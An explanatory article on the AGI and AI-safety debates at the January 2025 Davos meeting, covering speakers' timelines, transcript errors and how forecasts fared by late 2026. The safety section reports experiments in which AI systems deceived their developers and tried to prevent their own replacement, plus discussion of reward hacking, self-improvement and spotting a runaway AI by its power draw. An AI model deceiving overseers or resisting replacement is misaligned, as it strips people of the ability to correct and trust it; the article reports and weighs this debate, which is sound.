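# AGI timelines and AI safety at the World Economic Forum in Davos, January 2025

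## What took place at Davos in January 2025, and how well is it recorded?

The World Economic Forum is a Swiss non-profit foundation, started by the economist Klaus Schwab, that brings companies, governments and other organisations together. Its main event is the Annual Meeting, a week of talks each January in the Alpine resort of Davos. The 55th meeting ran from 20 to 24 January 2025 under the theme "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age". The Forum's closing news release reported around 500 sessions and workshops and close to 3,000 participants, including ministers, executives, academics and heads of international bodies (World Economic Forum, 2025). *5 top takeaways from Davos 2025* reports that more than 50 heads of state and government came (Markovitz, Whiting and Feingold, 2025).

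Artificial intelligence was discussed throughout the programme. The people who build it disagreed in public about when it would overtake human ability, whether anyone could control it, and whether to slow its development. That same week, Donald Trump returned to the White House and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

Participants at Davos sign no treaties and pass no regulations, and a chief executive who makes a prediction on stage has no obligation to follow up with the Forum. The AGI panel ended with a show of hands on whether to slow down, but the result was not binding. A forecast made at Davos is therefore only as authoritative as the person who made it. The audience is unusual, however, because some of the ministers who write AI policy and the investors who pay for data centres are in town.

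### Sessions, side events and speakers

The Forum runs an official programme at Davos, and a second, looser one takes place around it. Big Technology's *Davos Dispatch* describes the "houses" of this second programme, chalets and hotels that countries and companies rent for their own panels and dinners. Media companies run some of these houses, such as the Wall Street Journal's Journal House. Dario Amodei, whose forecasts drew much of the attention, spoke in one official session and gave several interviews outside it. This matters for the debate about AI because other speakers can object to a claim made on a panel, whereas only the host can do so in an interview.

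| Date and local time | Occasion | Moderator or interviewer | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | TIME100 Davos Dinner (side event) | Sam Jacobs, TIME | Dario Amodei |
| 21 January, 09:30 | "Folding Science" (official) | Alison Snyder | Demis Hassabis, Ardem Patapoutian |
| 22 January, 13:15 | "The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?" (official; Congress Centre, Sanada room) | Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi, Andrew Ng, Jonathan Ross, Thomas Wolf |
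| 23 January, 09:00 | "Debating Technology" (official town hall) | Ina Turpen Fried, Axios | Yann LeCun, Dava Newman |
| 23 January, 10:45 | "Technology in the World" (official) | Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic | Dario Amodei, Marc Benioff, Albert Bourla, Dara Khosrowshahi, Ruth Porat, Mark Rutte |
| Same week | Zurich House (side event) | Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist | Dario Amodei |
| Same week | Journal House and CNBC (press interviews) | Wall Street Journal; CNBC | Dario Amodei |

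Most of these people had a commercial interest in AI. Amodei is chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and depends on investors who expect such models to keep improving. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and has a spin-out company, Isomorphic, that designs drugs with AI. Patapoutian, his partner on stage, is a neuroscientist at Scripps Research who uses AlphaFold and called himself a hobbyist in AI.

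LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which lets outsiders download its models, and he argued that freely available models would dominate the industry. Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, a website where developers share such models, so he too had a commercial interest in openness. Ross founded Groq, which makes AI chips. He told the AGI panel that countries would compete for processing power, which would be a source of demand for Groq's chips. Ng helped found Google Brain, an AI research group at Google, and later started DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build with AI.

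Three of the speakers came from universities. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, is one of the founders of modern AI research and now argues for regulation and much more work on safety. Choi, a professor at Stanford, studies how language models acquire knowledge and values. Newman directs the MIT Media Lab. A fourth academic, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, sat on an official panel called "The Purpose of Science" on the morning of 23 January, according to a Forum caption in Flickr's *All Photos Tagged AIAdoption*. That panel began at the same hour as "Debating Technology".

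Amodei's fellow panellists in "Technology in the World" were mostly sellers or customers of AI. They were Porat of Google's parent Alphabet, Benioff of the software company Salesforce, Khosrowshahi of Uber, Bourla of Pfizer, and Rutte, the secretary-general of NATO. Benioff told the audience that Salesforce had run the meeting's information systems for more than a decade, and that the conference app now included one of its AI agents, which recommended sessions. The World Economic Forum's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes the session of that name as a collaboration with the magazine The Atlantic, whose chief executive moderated it.

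### What the speakers meant by AGI

The systems under discussion were mainly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. They read and write in tokens, units the size of a word or part of one. Training and running them takes compute, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips. An open-weight model's trained parameters (its "weights") are public, so anyone can download and run the model. Speakers at Davos tended to call this "open source", though LeCun conceded on stage that Meta's models do not strictly qualify. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue the goals its developers and users intend.

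Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define, but it usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do. Superintelligence means AI well beyond the best human ability across most fields. Thompson opened the AGI panel by saying that nobody would spend time on definitions. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), the speakers had tried out the usual definition of AGI in the green room beforehand and split evenly on whether to accept it.

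Wolf broke the rule within minutes. He said he did not think there would be AGI at all, and offered a deliberately arbitrary definition of it as an AI that makes $100 billion. He expected many systems of differing strength, with no single threshold for AGI. Ross pointed out that people had already changed the threshold several times. They had expected machine intelligence to follow soon after the calculator, then after computers won at chess, then at Go. For a while the test was whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation (the Turing test), and now some people ask whether it can earn a million dollars.

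Amodei avoids the term AGI because, as TIME reported, it reminds people of science fiction. At the TIME100 dinner he spoke instead of "powerful AI", by which he means systems better than almost all people at almost all tasks. He wanted a sober discussion of what such a system could do, given the limits of physics and the slowness of human institutions. Because his definition says "almost", a system could meet it and still fail at some things any adult can do, in which case it would not count as AGI under the definition from the green room.

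Hassabis instead measures AGI against the human mind, because it is the only general intelligence anyone has seen. According to the summary of his remarks in Digital Watch's *Folding Science / DAVOS 2025* (2025), true AGI will require breakthroughs in reasoning and creativity. Amodei and Hassabis may therefore name different years partly because they expect different rates of progress and partly because they mean different things by AGI.

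### How much of the meeting was about AI

Digital Watch, a policy news service run by the diplomatic training foundation Diplo, covered the sessions it classed as dealing with AI and digital matters. Its *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* (2025) reports a total of 75 sessions, 329 speakers and 516,782 words. "AI" came up 1,814 times, about once every 285 words, compared with 275 mentions of "risk" and 221 of "cyber". The AGI panel had the most mentions of "AI", with 100.

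The 75 sessions were roughly 15% of the Forum's 500, but the group includes sessions on cryptocurrency, cyber security and digital health, so fewer than 75 were mainly about AI. People could also be expected to talk about AI in sessions chosen for their digital subject. The count does show that AI was the leading topic among the technologies.

Diplo also describes how the mood at Davos changed. In 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, people there talked about it as both a marvel and a possible threat to humanity's existence. By 2024 they were more hopeful about AI and gloomier about geopolitics. In 2025, according to Diplo, talk of extinction gave way to talk of job losses, misinformation, cyber attacks and the practicalities of using AI in companies. Its report describes this change under the heading "End of the 'AI Doom' Era".

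That is probably fair for the programme as a whole, since most of the sessions on Diplo's list concern industries, health care, government services or finance. It fits the AGI panel poorly, because Bengio told that audience that the future of humanity was at stake, and much of the session was spent debating whether he was right. Diplo writes of a decline in comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, yet Ross and Bengio each made one on the panel, to argue opposite points. *AGI at Davos*, from the trade site RCR Wireless, described the panel as divided over existential risk. The Financial Times reported the same split across the week, with some executives warning of threats to humanity and others calling the fears overblown, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *AI leaders reopen debate on risks of new technologies and Stargate project* (2025). Diplo also lists DeepSeek as largely missing from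 the discussions, although Thompson raised it with the AGI panel, saying that many people in the field were talking about it.

### How far to trust the records

The Forum's own video is the best evidence for the official sessions. Its session pages also have a short description, and some list the speakers, but the page for the AGI panel has no transcript. Most people who want to search or quote the debate will therefore use Digital Watch, which publishes a machine-made transcript and a summary of each session it covered. The summaries are weaker evidence than the transcripts.

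In the AGI panel's summary, Ross says that DeepSeek trained its model on 4,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI, but in the transcript the number is "about 2,000". He also says in the summary that the training data were publicly available, whereas in the transcript he accuses DeepSeek of scraping data from OpenAI.

Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025) gets statements wrong as well as numbers. According to the summary, Amodei worried that AI might increase inequality. In the transcript, Thompson raises that question, Porat answers it, and Amodei does not take it up. The mistake is easy to miss because Amodei had expressed this view at the TIME100 dinner three days earlier, where he said that AI, without intervention, could make the concentration of wealth five or ten times more extreme. The summary also attributes to Khosrowshahi a forecast that a significant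 portion of Uber rides could be in autonomous vehicles by 2030. He gives no such date in the transcript, where he looks 15 or 20 years ahead. The worst error is the claim that Rutte recommended AI tools as a way to strengthen centrist parties. After some general praise for AI, he actually said that those parties were losing voters over migration and climate policy, and that this had "nothing to do with AI".

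The transcripts also contain errors. Digital Watch's software merged Ross's company with Ng's surname to produce the "founder, CEO of Grok and Ring"; a photo caption from the World Economic Forum (2025) gives both men's correct titles. One line quotes Bengio as saying that 97% of humans are sociopaths, which he is very unlikely to have said. Some remarks are credited to the wrong speaker. The start of Amodei's answer about the speed of AI, just before his best-known forecast, and Porat's remark that she has had cancer twice both appear under Thompson's name.

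Two transcripts of "Debating Technology" exist, so they can be checked against each other. LeCun ends a plea for open source by naming an institution that has been promoting it. The World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* gives the name as MIT, and Digital Watch's *Debating Technology / Davos 2025* (2025) gives it as Meta. Either would make sense, since LeCun worked at Meta and Newman of MIT was beside him. Digital Watch has the better text elsewhere, where LeCun says that users can get a model "jailbroken", meaning tricked out of its safety training. The Forum's version has "a job you can do" instead. On a later podcast transcript, the Forum warns that speech recognition software produced the text and that readers should check it against the audio.

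The Forum's written coverage is also unreliable. *AI, tech and the intelligent age at Davos 2025* (World Economic Forum, 2025) lists remarks by Nick Clegg of Meta and the political scientist Ian Bremmer under "Technology in the World". Neither man is on the speaker list in the World Economic Forum's *Technology in the World*, and Digital Watch places both in a different session, on national security. A highlight video that the World Economic Forum (2025) released afterwards presents Amodei, Ng, Bengio and Choi as if they had been in one discussion. Amodei spoke on a different day from the other three and never had to answer Ng or Bengio on stage.

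A quotation from an official session is reasonably reliable if it appears in the transcript and makes sense there, but only the video can settle a disputed word or number. Records of the side events are more uneven. TIME published a short article about its dinner that includes a few quotations from Amodei. There is a video of the Zurich House interview, and Zurich's *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025) states that Economist Impact programmed the event and Zurich Insurance sponsored it.

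## When did the speakers expect AI to surpass people, and how have their forecasts fared?

Dario Amodei gave the nearest dates of any of these speakers, and he put them a little differently each time. At Journal House he said he was "relatively confident" that within two or three years models would gradually become better than people at almost everything, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"*. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"* includes a more hesitant passage from the same interview, in which he said he did not know whether it would be 2027 and thought it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". He also gave CNBC an interview in Davos, which Browne (2025) later quoted in *AI that can match humans at any task will be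 here*. On the official panel of 23 January he named calendar years.

| Occasion | Forecast | Hedge | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal House | Better than people at almost everything in two or three years, perhaps in 2027 | "Relatively confident"; plausibly longer | Early 2027 to early 2028, or somewhat later |
| CNBC | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two or three years | None in the published quotation | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
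| "Technology in the World" | Broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things "by 2026 or 2027" | "My guess"; "still not certain" | End of 2026 or end of 2027 |

The deadlines therefore run from the end of 2026 to early 2028. Press accounts tended to drop the hedges, and Windows Central's headline also wrongly included robotics ("even [in] robotics") among the areas where AI would surpass people within three years. In the interview, Amodei put robotics in a later stage, when AI would "eventually" be better than all humans at everything, and he gave no date for that.

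He has kept to these dates. Windows Central notes that he had already named 2026 or 2027 the year before. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, forecasts that AI may be "more capable than everyone in only 1–2 years", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That means early 2027 to early 2028, the same window as in the CNBC interview, although surpassing "everyone" is harder than surpassing "almost all humans".

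### Why Amodei expected it so soon

Amodei's case starts from scaling laws. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he explained that relatively simple algorithms produce systems that are better at cognitive tasks across the board when developers give them more computation and data. He and several future co-founders of Anthropic noticed this in 2019 and 2020 at OpenAI, where he co-wrote the paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The Decoder notes that DeepMind's later Chinchilla research refined the estimate of how much data a model needs.

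The paper measures a model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next token of text it has not seen. Loss (L) falls as a power of training compute (C), roughly L ∝ C^(−0.05), so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Each extra chip therefore reduces the loss by less than the one before. Progress can still be fast if companies keep multiplying their compute and researchers keep improving the algorithms. Amodei told the panel that exponentials start slowly and then quickly speed up.

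A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but it does not show how low the loss must be for the model to do a job, such as a biologist's, better than a person. Amodei based that part of his forecast on what he had seen models do. He said they were starting to match PhD students in areas such as mathematics, programming and biology, and that he had become more confident over the previous three to six months.

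He also argued from the field's history. Weights & Biases' *Anthropic CEO makes AGI predictions* reports that he told CNBC that several times in his ten years of research, experts believed they had hit a wall, and each time they found a way around it. This is a good reason to be sceptical when someone next announces that progress has stopped, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will surpass people by any particular year.

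The speakers also disagreed about reasoning, which several thought language models lacked. Amodei told the Wall Street Journal that reasoning was not a totally new method. He said models start to think and reflect more when developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. If he was right, companies could improve reasoning mostly through more training of a kind they already knew how to do.

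### Why the benefits would come more slowly

Amodei expected the world to change more slowly than the models. On the panel he explained this with the term "marginal returns to intelligence", from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much output rises with one more unit of labour, land or capital when everything else stays the same, and he asked the same about intelligence. He did not think that even a "country of geniuses", millions of agents in a data centre, all better than humans at everything, would immediately solve all the world's problems. He thought the physical world, deployment time and often the law would hold them back.

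His main example was drug development. Companies would still have to run clinical trials, however clever the AI, but he thought early-stage trials could answer some of the questions that now need late-stage ones, and laboratory tests could answer some that now need early-stage trials. Simulation could increasingly replace parts of the process. His guess, which he called "not a very exact science", was that biology could make 100 years of progress in the first five or ten years after powerful AI exists. On his own dates for powerful AI, that progress would be complete between 2032 and 2038.

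He attached a condition, "if we really get this AI stuff right". The World Economic Forum (2025) omitted it when publicising the remark, and wrote of a century of progress in science, though he had said "areas like biology". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* took its headline from his most speculative step. He thought a century of biology could reasonably be expected to double the human lifespan, so five to ten years of biology with AI might do the same. Nobody could confirm a doubled lifespan within ten years, because patients would first have to live to twice the usual age.

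He told the panel that the first step was a "virtual collaborator". Anthropic wanted an agent that could open Google Docs, use Slack and work with colleagues on tasks lasting hours to days, while a person checked in now and then as a manager would. At Journal House he described it writing code, testing it and deploying it to a test system. He suspected, but did not promise, that a "very strong version" would arrive in 2025, perhaps in the first half. That forecast is hard to score because he did not say how to measure "very strong".

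### Hassabis and the missing breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis was more cautious in "Folding Science" on 21 January. The moderator, Alison Snyder, said some technology leaders had brought their AGI dates forward in the previous eight weeks, and asked why he still thought breakthroughs were necessary. According to the Digital Watch transcript, he replied that AI was overhyped in the near term and underappreciated in the medium to long term. He suspected that one or two things were missing and would take "more of a five-year timescale", which points to about 2030, but he acknowledged that scaling alone might be enough.

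He named gaps in reasoning, planning and creativity. He asked whether a system could come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew at the time, or invent the board game Go "rather than just play a great move". He thought no existing system was close. He said people who predicted AGI for that year or the next might have "slight ulterior motives", such as raising a lot of money. He named no one, and Amodei's range only partly overlaps with those years, but the point applies to Anthropic because it relies on investors.

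In March 2025, according to Browne, Hassabis gave his best-known forecast, that AGI would arrive in five to ten years. He had also mentioned a "five, 10-year timescale" at Davos, but there he was talking about how transformative AI would be. He gave a shorter estimate in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview held at DeepMind's London offices and released during the Davos week, in which he says AGI is "probably three to five years away".

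In January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei shared a stage at Davos, which they had not done the year before, for a session called "The Day After AGI". Hassabis said that people would be in "uncharted territory" once AGI arrived, according to the World Economic Forum. That month Fortune (2026) still gave his estimate as five to ten years, which made the implied dates most of a year later than they had been in March. By May he had shortened his estimate because he was increasingly confident in the industry's technical approach, and he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner. This returned his estimate to about 2030, the same as at Davos in 2025.

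He also made two forecasts with much closer deadlines. He said AI was "very close to some big breakthroughs" in solving mathematical conjectures, probably in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year* (2025) quotes his hope that Isomorphic, his drug company, would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025. Isomorphic missed that date, and in January 2026 Hassabis moved it to the end of 2026. The delay fits Amodei's argument about the physical world, although one company's schedule can slip for many reasons.

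### The AGI panel

The widest disagreement about dates came in the AGI panel on 22 January. Andrew Ng hoped for AGI and superintelligence "maybe within the next few decades or hundreds of years". He expected the laws of physics to limit AI eventually but thought the ceiling was extremely high, so his long timeline did not come from doubt that machines could reach human level, and he gave no other reason for it.

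Yoshua Bengio answered that many people thought it could take much less than centuries, or even decades. He gave no date himself and argued mainly about how far AI could go. He said that the brain is a biological machine and that machines already beat people at particular tasks. Digital systems can also learn from far more data than people can and exchange information with each other far faster. A machine with only human-level reasoning would therefore have abilities that no human has. This matters for Amodei's forecast because it suggests that AI could pass people in many fields well before it matched them in all.

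Yejin Choi gave the most specific reason to doubt the current approach. She compared training a language model to raising a baby on broadband and making it read the New York Times from day one, with no chance to ask a question. Such a system can pass bar exams and still make silly mistakes. She thought its intelligence was limited by what people have put on the internet and what programmers can check automatically. It is easy to write a program that checks answers in chess, Go, mathematics and coding, so a model can practise beyond human examples, but nobody has such a program for most other work. Choi did not think the "current recipe" would get past these limits, though she believed it could go very far and expected researchers to come up with different ideas.

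Jonathan Ross also thought there were "some pretty hard steps left". Language models at the time mostly produced one token after another without revision, which he compared to writing a report with no backspace or delete key. By that standard, he said, models were already more intuitive than people, but they were worse at slow, deliberate thought. He said this was changing because of "test time compute", which means letting a model do more processing before it answers.

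Thomas Wolf rejected any single threshold, which also meant objecting to the idea of a date. He argued that human intelligence varies within a narrow range, which people mistake for a line that AI will cross. On this view, Amodei's "almost all tasks" describes a gradual process, and people could reasonably disagree about the year it finished.

### LeCun's case against language models

In "Debating Technology", Yann LeCun said that the "shelf life" of large language models was probably three to five years, after which nobody "in their right mind" would use one as the central component of an AI system. He ruled out human-level AI within two years. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said language models lacked four abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning.

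He argued that language is simple compared with the physical world. A language model cannot predict exactly which word comes next, but it can assign a probability to every word in the dictionary. No such list exists for everything that could happen next in a video, and he called predicting video with the same techniques "completely intractable". Systems would instead need a mental model of the world to predict the consequences of their actions and plan.

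He supported this with a calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or close to 10^14 bytes. That is almost all the public text on the internet, and a person would need several hundred thousand years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in around two megabytes a second through the eyes, also about 10^14 bytes. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is weakened because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, so equal numbers of bytes can hold very different amounts of information.

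Hassabis had reached a different conclusion two days earlier. He said AI systems seemed able to learn about things like weight from language and video alone, although some neuroscientists believed that a mind had to act in the world to understand them. He expected acting in the world to make systems more intelligent, but it did not seem necessary for acquiring intelligence. LeCun still disagreed in January 2026, when Fortune reported that his new venture planned to build world models from video and that he thought training on text alone would never reach human-level intelligence.

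### The forecasts against AI in December 2026

Some parts of Amodei's prediction have fared better than others. In mathematics, AI has clearly passed almost all humans. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. The best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some logic problems are, with a machine-checked proof that Lance Fortnow discussed in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Hassabis was right that breakthroughs on conjectures were coming, though he expected them too soon. These results don't meet his harder test, whether AI can invent a theory like relativity, because people had already posed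 the problems.

AI has advanced nearly as far in software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days. That is well beyond the "hours to days" described for the virtual collaborator. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reported that a team of the ten best forecasting bots statistically tied with ten professional forecasters. This meets Amodei's wording, because professionals are much better at forecasting than almost everyone else.

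These results are strong evidence against LeCun's statement that language models could not reason. His point about the physical world has held up better. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that the best language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts when given a simulated humanoid robot and ten tasks. That would be a poor score for most adults using their own bodies, but it is much better than LeCun expected, since he thought language models would be no use for such tasks. The result is little evidence against Amodei's forecast, because he had expected robotics to come later.

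"Almost all tasks" is the most doubtful part of the forecast, even for desk work. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Choi drew a similar boundary at Davos. Mathematics and much of programming have checkable answers, so success there does not by itself show that AI will do as well in management, teaching or policy. The three researchers still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

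Scaling has not slowed down since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026). Amodei's argument about marginal returns has also held up well. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%; much of the extra code had not turned into finished products.

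Most of the deadlines from Davos, including all of Amodei's for powerful AI, were still open on 5 December 2026:

| Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hassabis's revised date for AI-designed drugs in trials; the earlier of Amodei's two years |
| 23 January 2027 | End of the two years in which LeCun ruled out human-level AI |
| 31 December 2027 | The later of Amodei's two years |
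| January 2028 | Upper end of Amodei's "two or three years" |
| January 2028 to January 2030 | LeCun's end of the shelf life of language models |
| About 2030 | Hassabis's date for the missing breakthroughs |
| 2032 to 2038 | Amodei's century of progress in biology |

Ng's forecast has no useful deadline. Only an early arrival of AGI could prove it wrong, and the panel had not agreed on what would count as AGI.

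## Could advanced AI be controlled, and should its development slow down?

Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio had the main argument about safety at Davos, on the AGI panel of 22 January. Both hoped that everyone would one day have powerful AI to use. Ng thought developers could achieve this by correcting faults as they appeared. Bengio thought this approach might fail once machines were as clever as people, and that the consequences could be irreversible.

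### Ng's laptop and Bengio's agents

Ng regards AI as a tool. According to the transcript from Digital Watch, he looked forward to AGI because it would give everyone an "army of interns". He said doctors and tutors cost a lot because intelligence is expensive, and he wanted to make it cheap. He compared calling AI dangerous to calling a laptop dangerous, since people can do awful things with a laptop and the remedy is to outlaw those things. When his own AI systems did something bad, he programmed them to stop. He admitted that his control was imperfect but said that people's ability to control AI improved every year. His model was aviation, where engineers find the cause of a crash and fix it.

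Bengio agreed that people want AI to be a tool, but he did not think researchers were building one. He said they had modeled AI on human intelligence, and humans both understand the world and have agency, meaning they act on goals of their own. He wanted machines that understand the world but have no agency. He said systems that learn by imitating people were picking up agency even though nobody had programmed it. As evidence, he cited experiments from the previous year in which AI systems had deceived their developers and tried to prevent their own replacement. He said nobody knows how to control a machine at human level, let alone above it, and asked Ng how he could be sure that someone would find out.

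Ng replied that he had seen the studies and that his team's newsletter had covered them. He thought the models had learned deception from people on the internet, and he was glad that researchers had gone looking for it. The next step was to "put a stop to this". The two men therefore agreed on what the experiments had found, and even on much of the cause. They differed on these points:

| Question | Ng | Bengio |
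|---|---|---|
| What is advanced AI? | A tool that does what its user wants | Increasingly an agent with its own goals |
| What do the experiments show? | Faults that developers can now remove | Early signs of a problem that will probably grow as AI gets smarter |
| Will control keep up with ability? | It improves every year | Nobody knows, and the problem may have no solution |
| What should people do while they are unsure? | Speed up both AI and research on control | Act cautiously, because the possible loss is so large |

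Much of this disagreement depends on whether people would get a second chance after a failure. Aviation could improve by trial and error because after a crash, other people are alive to investigate it and ground similar aircraft. Bengio feared a failure that people could not correct afterwards. Ng did not explain how his method would deal with such a failure, and Bengio did not show that one was likely. An experiment that provokes deception shows that a model is capable of it, but provides little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use or whether the model could defeat a serious attempt to shut it down.

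Ng also made the opposing view sound stranger than it was by describing it as the belief that AI is a "sentient alien being". Bengio's argument does not depend on AI being sentient. A chess program plays to win without feeling anything, and a more capable system could resist shutdown because being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task.

The comparison with aircraft also omits the fact that regulators certify a new design before it carries passengers. More broadly, Max Tegmark said on his panel the next morning that he wanted to treat AI "like any other industry" and have basic safety standards, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *The Purpose of Science* (2025).

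### Values and rules

Yejin Choi tried to find common ground. She said that the more she learned about large language models, the less she felt she knew. She could follow either man's reasoning if she accepted his assumptions, but she said nobody knew whose assumptions were true, so people had to prepare for both possibilities. She said people could create AI without understanding it, just as parents can have a child without knowing how the body works. She wanted more funding for research into how these systems work, and more effort to apply them to problems such as wildfires.

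She also wanted developers to teach AI human values and norms, in addition to improving its benchmark scores. Internet text is a poor source for these because it includes awful things people write and news reports of awful things people have done. Parents teach children norms directly, and children think about them more as they grow up. Choi did not expect a model to develop good values just because it was good at mathematics.

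Jonathan Ross doubted that anyone could settle on the right values for a widely used AI, because it has too many users who disagree. He expected people to choose among AIs according to each one's values, which he called "a little bit of a democratic process". This might give users an assistant they like, but it would not protect third parties, because a fraudster could also choose an AI that suited his values.

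Ross was also hopeful about powerful AI because he thought that people find it easier to be good as they become stronger, and that societies treat people better than they did centuries ago. He argued that social media companies upset their users because that is an easy way to hold attention, whereas making people curious takes intelligence, which AI could supply. Nicholas Thompson, the moderator, said the idea that power leads to benevolence had sounded a little better a week earlier. Choi doubted that profit-seeking would lead companies to make the right decisions for humanity. Bengio said it would be great if Ross was right, but that nobody could be sure.

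On values, Bengio replied that stated norms leave loopholes. Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, but he said it had not solved the problem. Human laws have the same weakness, because someone who must both obey the law and make a lot of money will look for an interpretation that lets them do both. AI systems do this too, and he presumed that smarter ones would be worse.

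Bengio and Choi returned to the subject at Davos a year later, in the session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026). Choi hoped that an AI that understood human norms from the start would build the rest of its worldview on them. Bengio asked about reward hacking, where a system optimises something slightly different from what people wanted. She replied that no human spends a lifetime pursuing one reward, and that AI should likewise learn to trade off many values and consult someone when the right answer is unclear. That would help with a system that pursues a single aim to extremes, but a system with many values could still balance them badly, and its developers would have to notice.

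Thomas Wolf saw AI as a range of systems of differing strength. He wanted stricter rules for more capable models, with weaker ones left open for anyone to use and adapt. He recalled the early laws that made someone walk in front of a car with a red flag, and said societies had learned to manage cars through public discussion. Thompson asked whether he would remove a dangerous superintelligent model from Hugging Face. Wolf said he would push for careful safety studies like those done by government AI safety institutes, but he did not say he would remove the model. If a study began after the model was published, it would be too late to recall the copies people had already downloaded.

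### Whether AI could quickly improve itself

Thompson told the panel that at a dinner the night before, he had nominated a "most wrong idea in Davos". This was the belief that an AI will at some point cross a threshold, rapidly improve itself, and let its owner dominate everyone else. He heard it from both left and right, often as a reason why the United States must reach AGI before China. He doubted that such a threshold existed or that the process would be quick.

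Ng agreed with him. Engineers have used AI for years to design better chips, which then help to build better AI, so a feedback loop already exists. The loop is slow because someone has to build the factories, and physics limits how fast even a superintelligent AI could build a large one.

Bengio said it was impossible to know either way, and described how AI could repeatedly improve itself without new factories. An AI that rewrites its own code could produce better algorithms with each generation. Once developers have trained a model, they can also run hundreds of thousands or even a million copies of it. If the model were as good as the best AI researchers, the field would suddenly gain the equivalent of up to a million of them.

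These arguments are compatible because Ng's is about hardware and Bengio's is about software. The main question is how far software can improve while the stock of chips stays nearly the same. A million researchers would have to share those chips to test their ideas, so they would not make progress a million times faster than one. Dario Amodei had this kind of limit in mind when he spoke the next day about marginal returns to intelligence. Even very fast progress would not guarantee that one country dominated, because its rivals might be only slightly behind.

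People have since taken the idea that AI could improve itself more seriously. According to Digital Watch's summary in *The Day After AGI* (2026), Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI's growing ability to write code and do research was creating a self-improvement loop. Demis Hassabis was more cautious because he thought progress would be harder in the natural sciences than in coding and mathematics. METR found that pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, as one would expect if software were improving more quickly, but this does not show how much of the work AI did itself.

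### Ross's energy test

Ross thought people would notice a runaway AI by its electricity use. He joked that Godzilla could not exist because it would never find enough fish to eat. He said intelligence needs energy too, at one to three joules per token.

Bengio's million copies provide a test. Suppose that each one writes 50 tokens a second without a break:

1,000,000 copies × 50 tokens per second × 1 to 3 joules per token = 50 to 150 megawatts

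Suppose also that a million artificial researchers ran in a very large data centre, with 1,000 megawatts for its computers. They would need only 5% to 15% of that power, so the data centre could run roughly 7 to 20 million of them. A power meter would show the operator the load, but not whether the chips were serving customers or doing something nobody had asked for.

This estimate depends on uncertain assumptions. Ross did not say which models or chips his figure described, and a model that used ten times as much energy per token would need 500 to 1,500 megawatts, which would be easy to notice. The speed of 50 tokens a second is also a guess. The estimate leaves out cooling and any experiments the researchers ran, and those experiments could use more power than their thinking. Better algorithms, which Bengio expected such researchers to find, would cut the energy needed for the same work.

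Ross is right that growth cannot continue for long without a great deal of power, but a system could do serious damage well before it needed that much. A thousand copies would draw 50 to 150 kilowatts, which is negligible in a large data centre.

### Whether to slow down

Ng was the only panellist who argued that slowing down would be wrong. He said it would be "tragic", because the benefits of AI were far greater than the harms. His examples of the benefits were health care in India, software that makes ships 10% more fuel-efficient, and climate models. He also asked for faster research on how to control and understand AI, alongside faster development.

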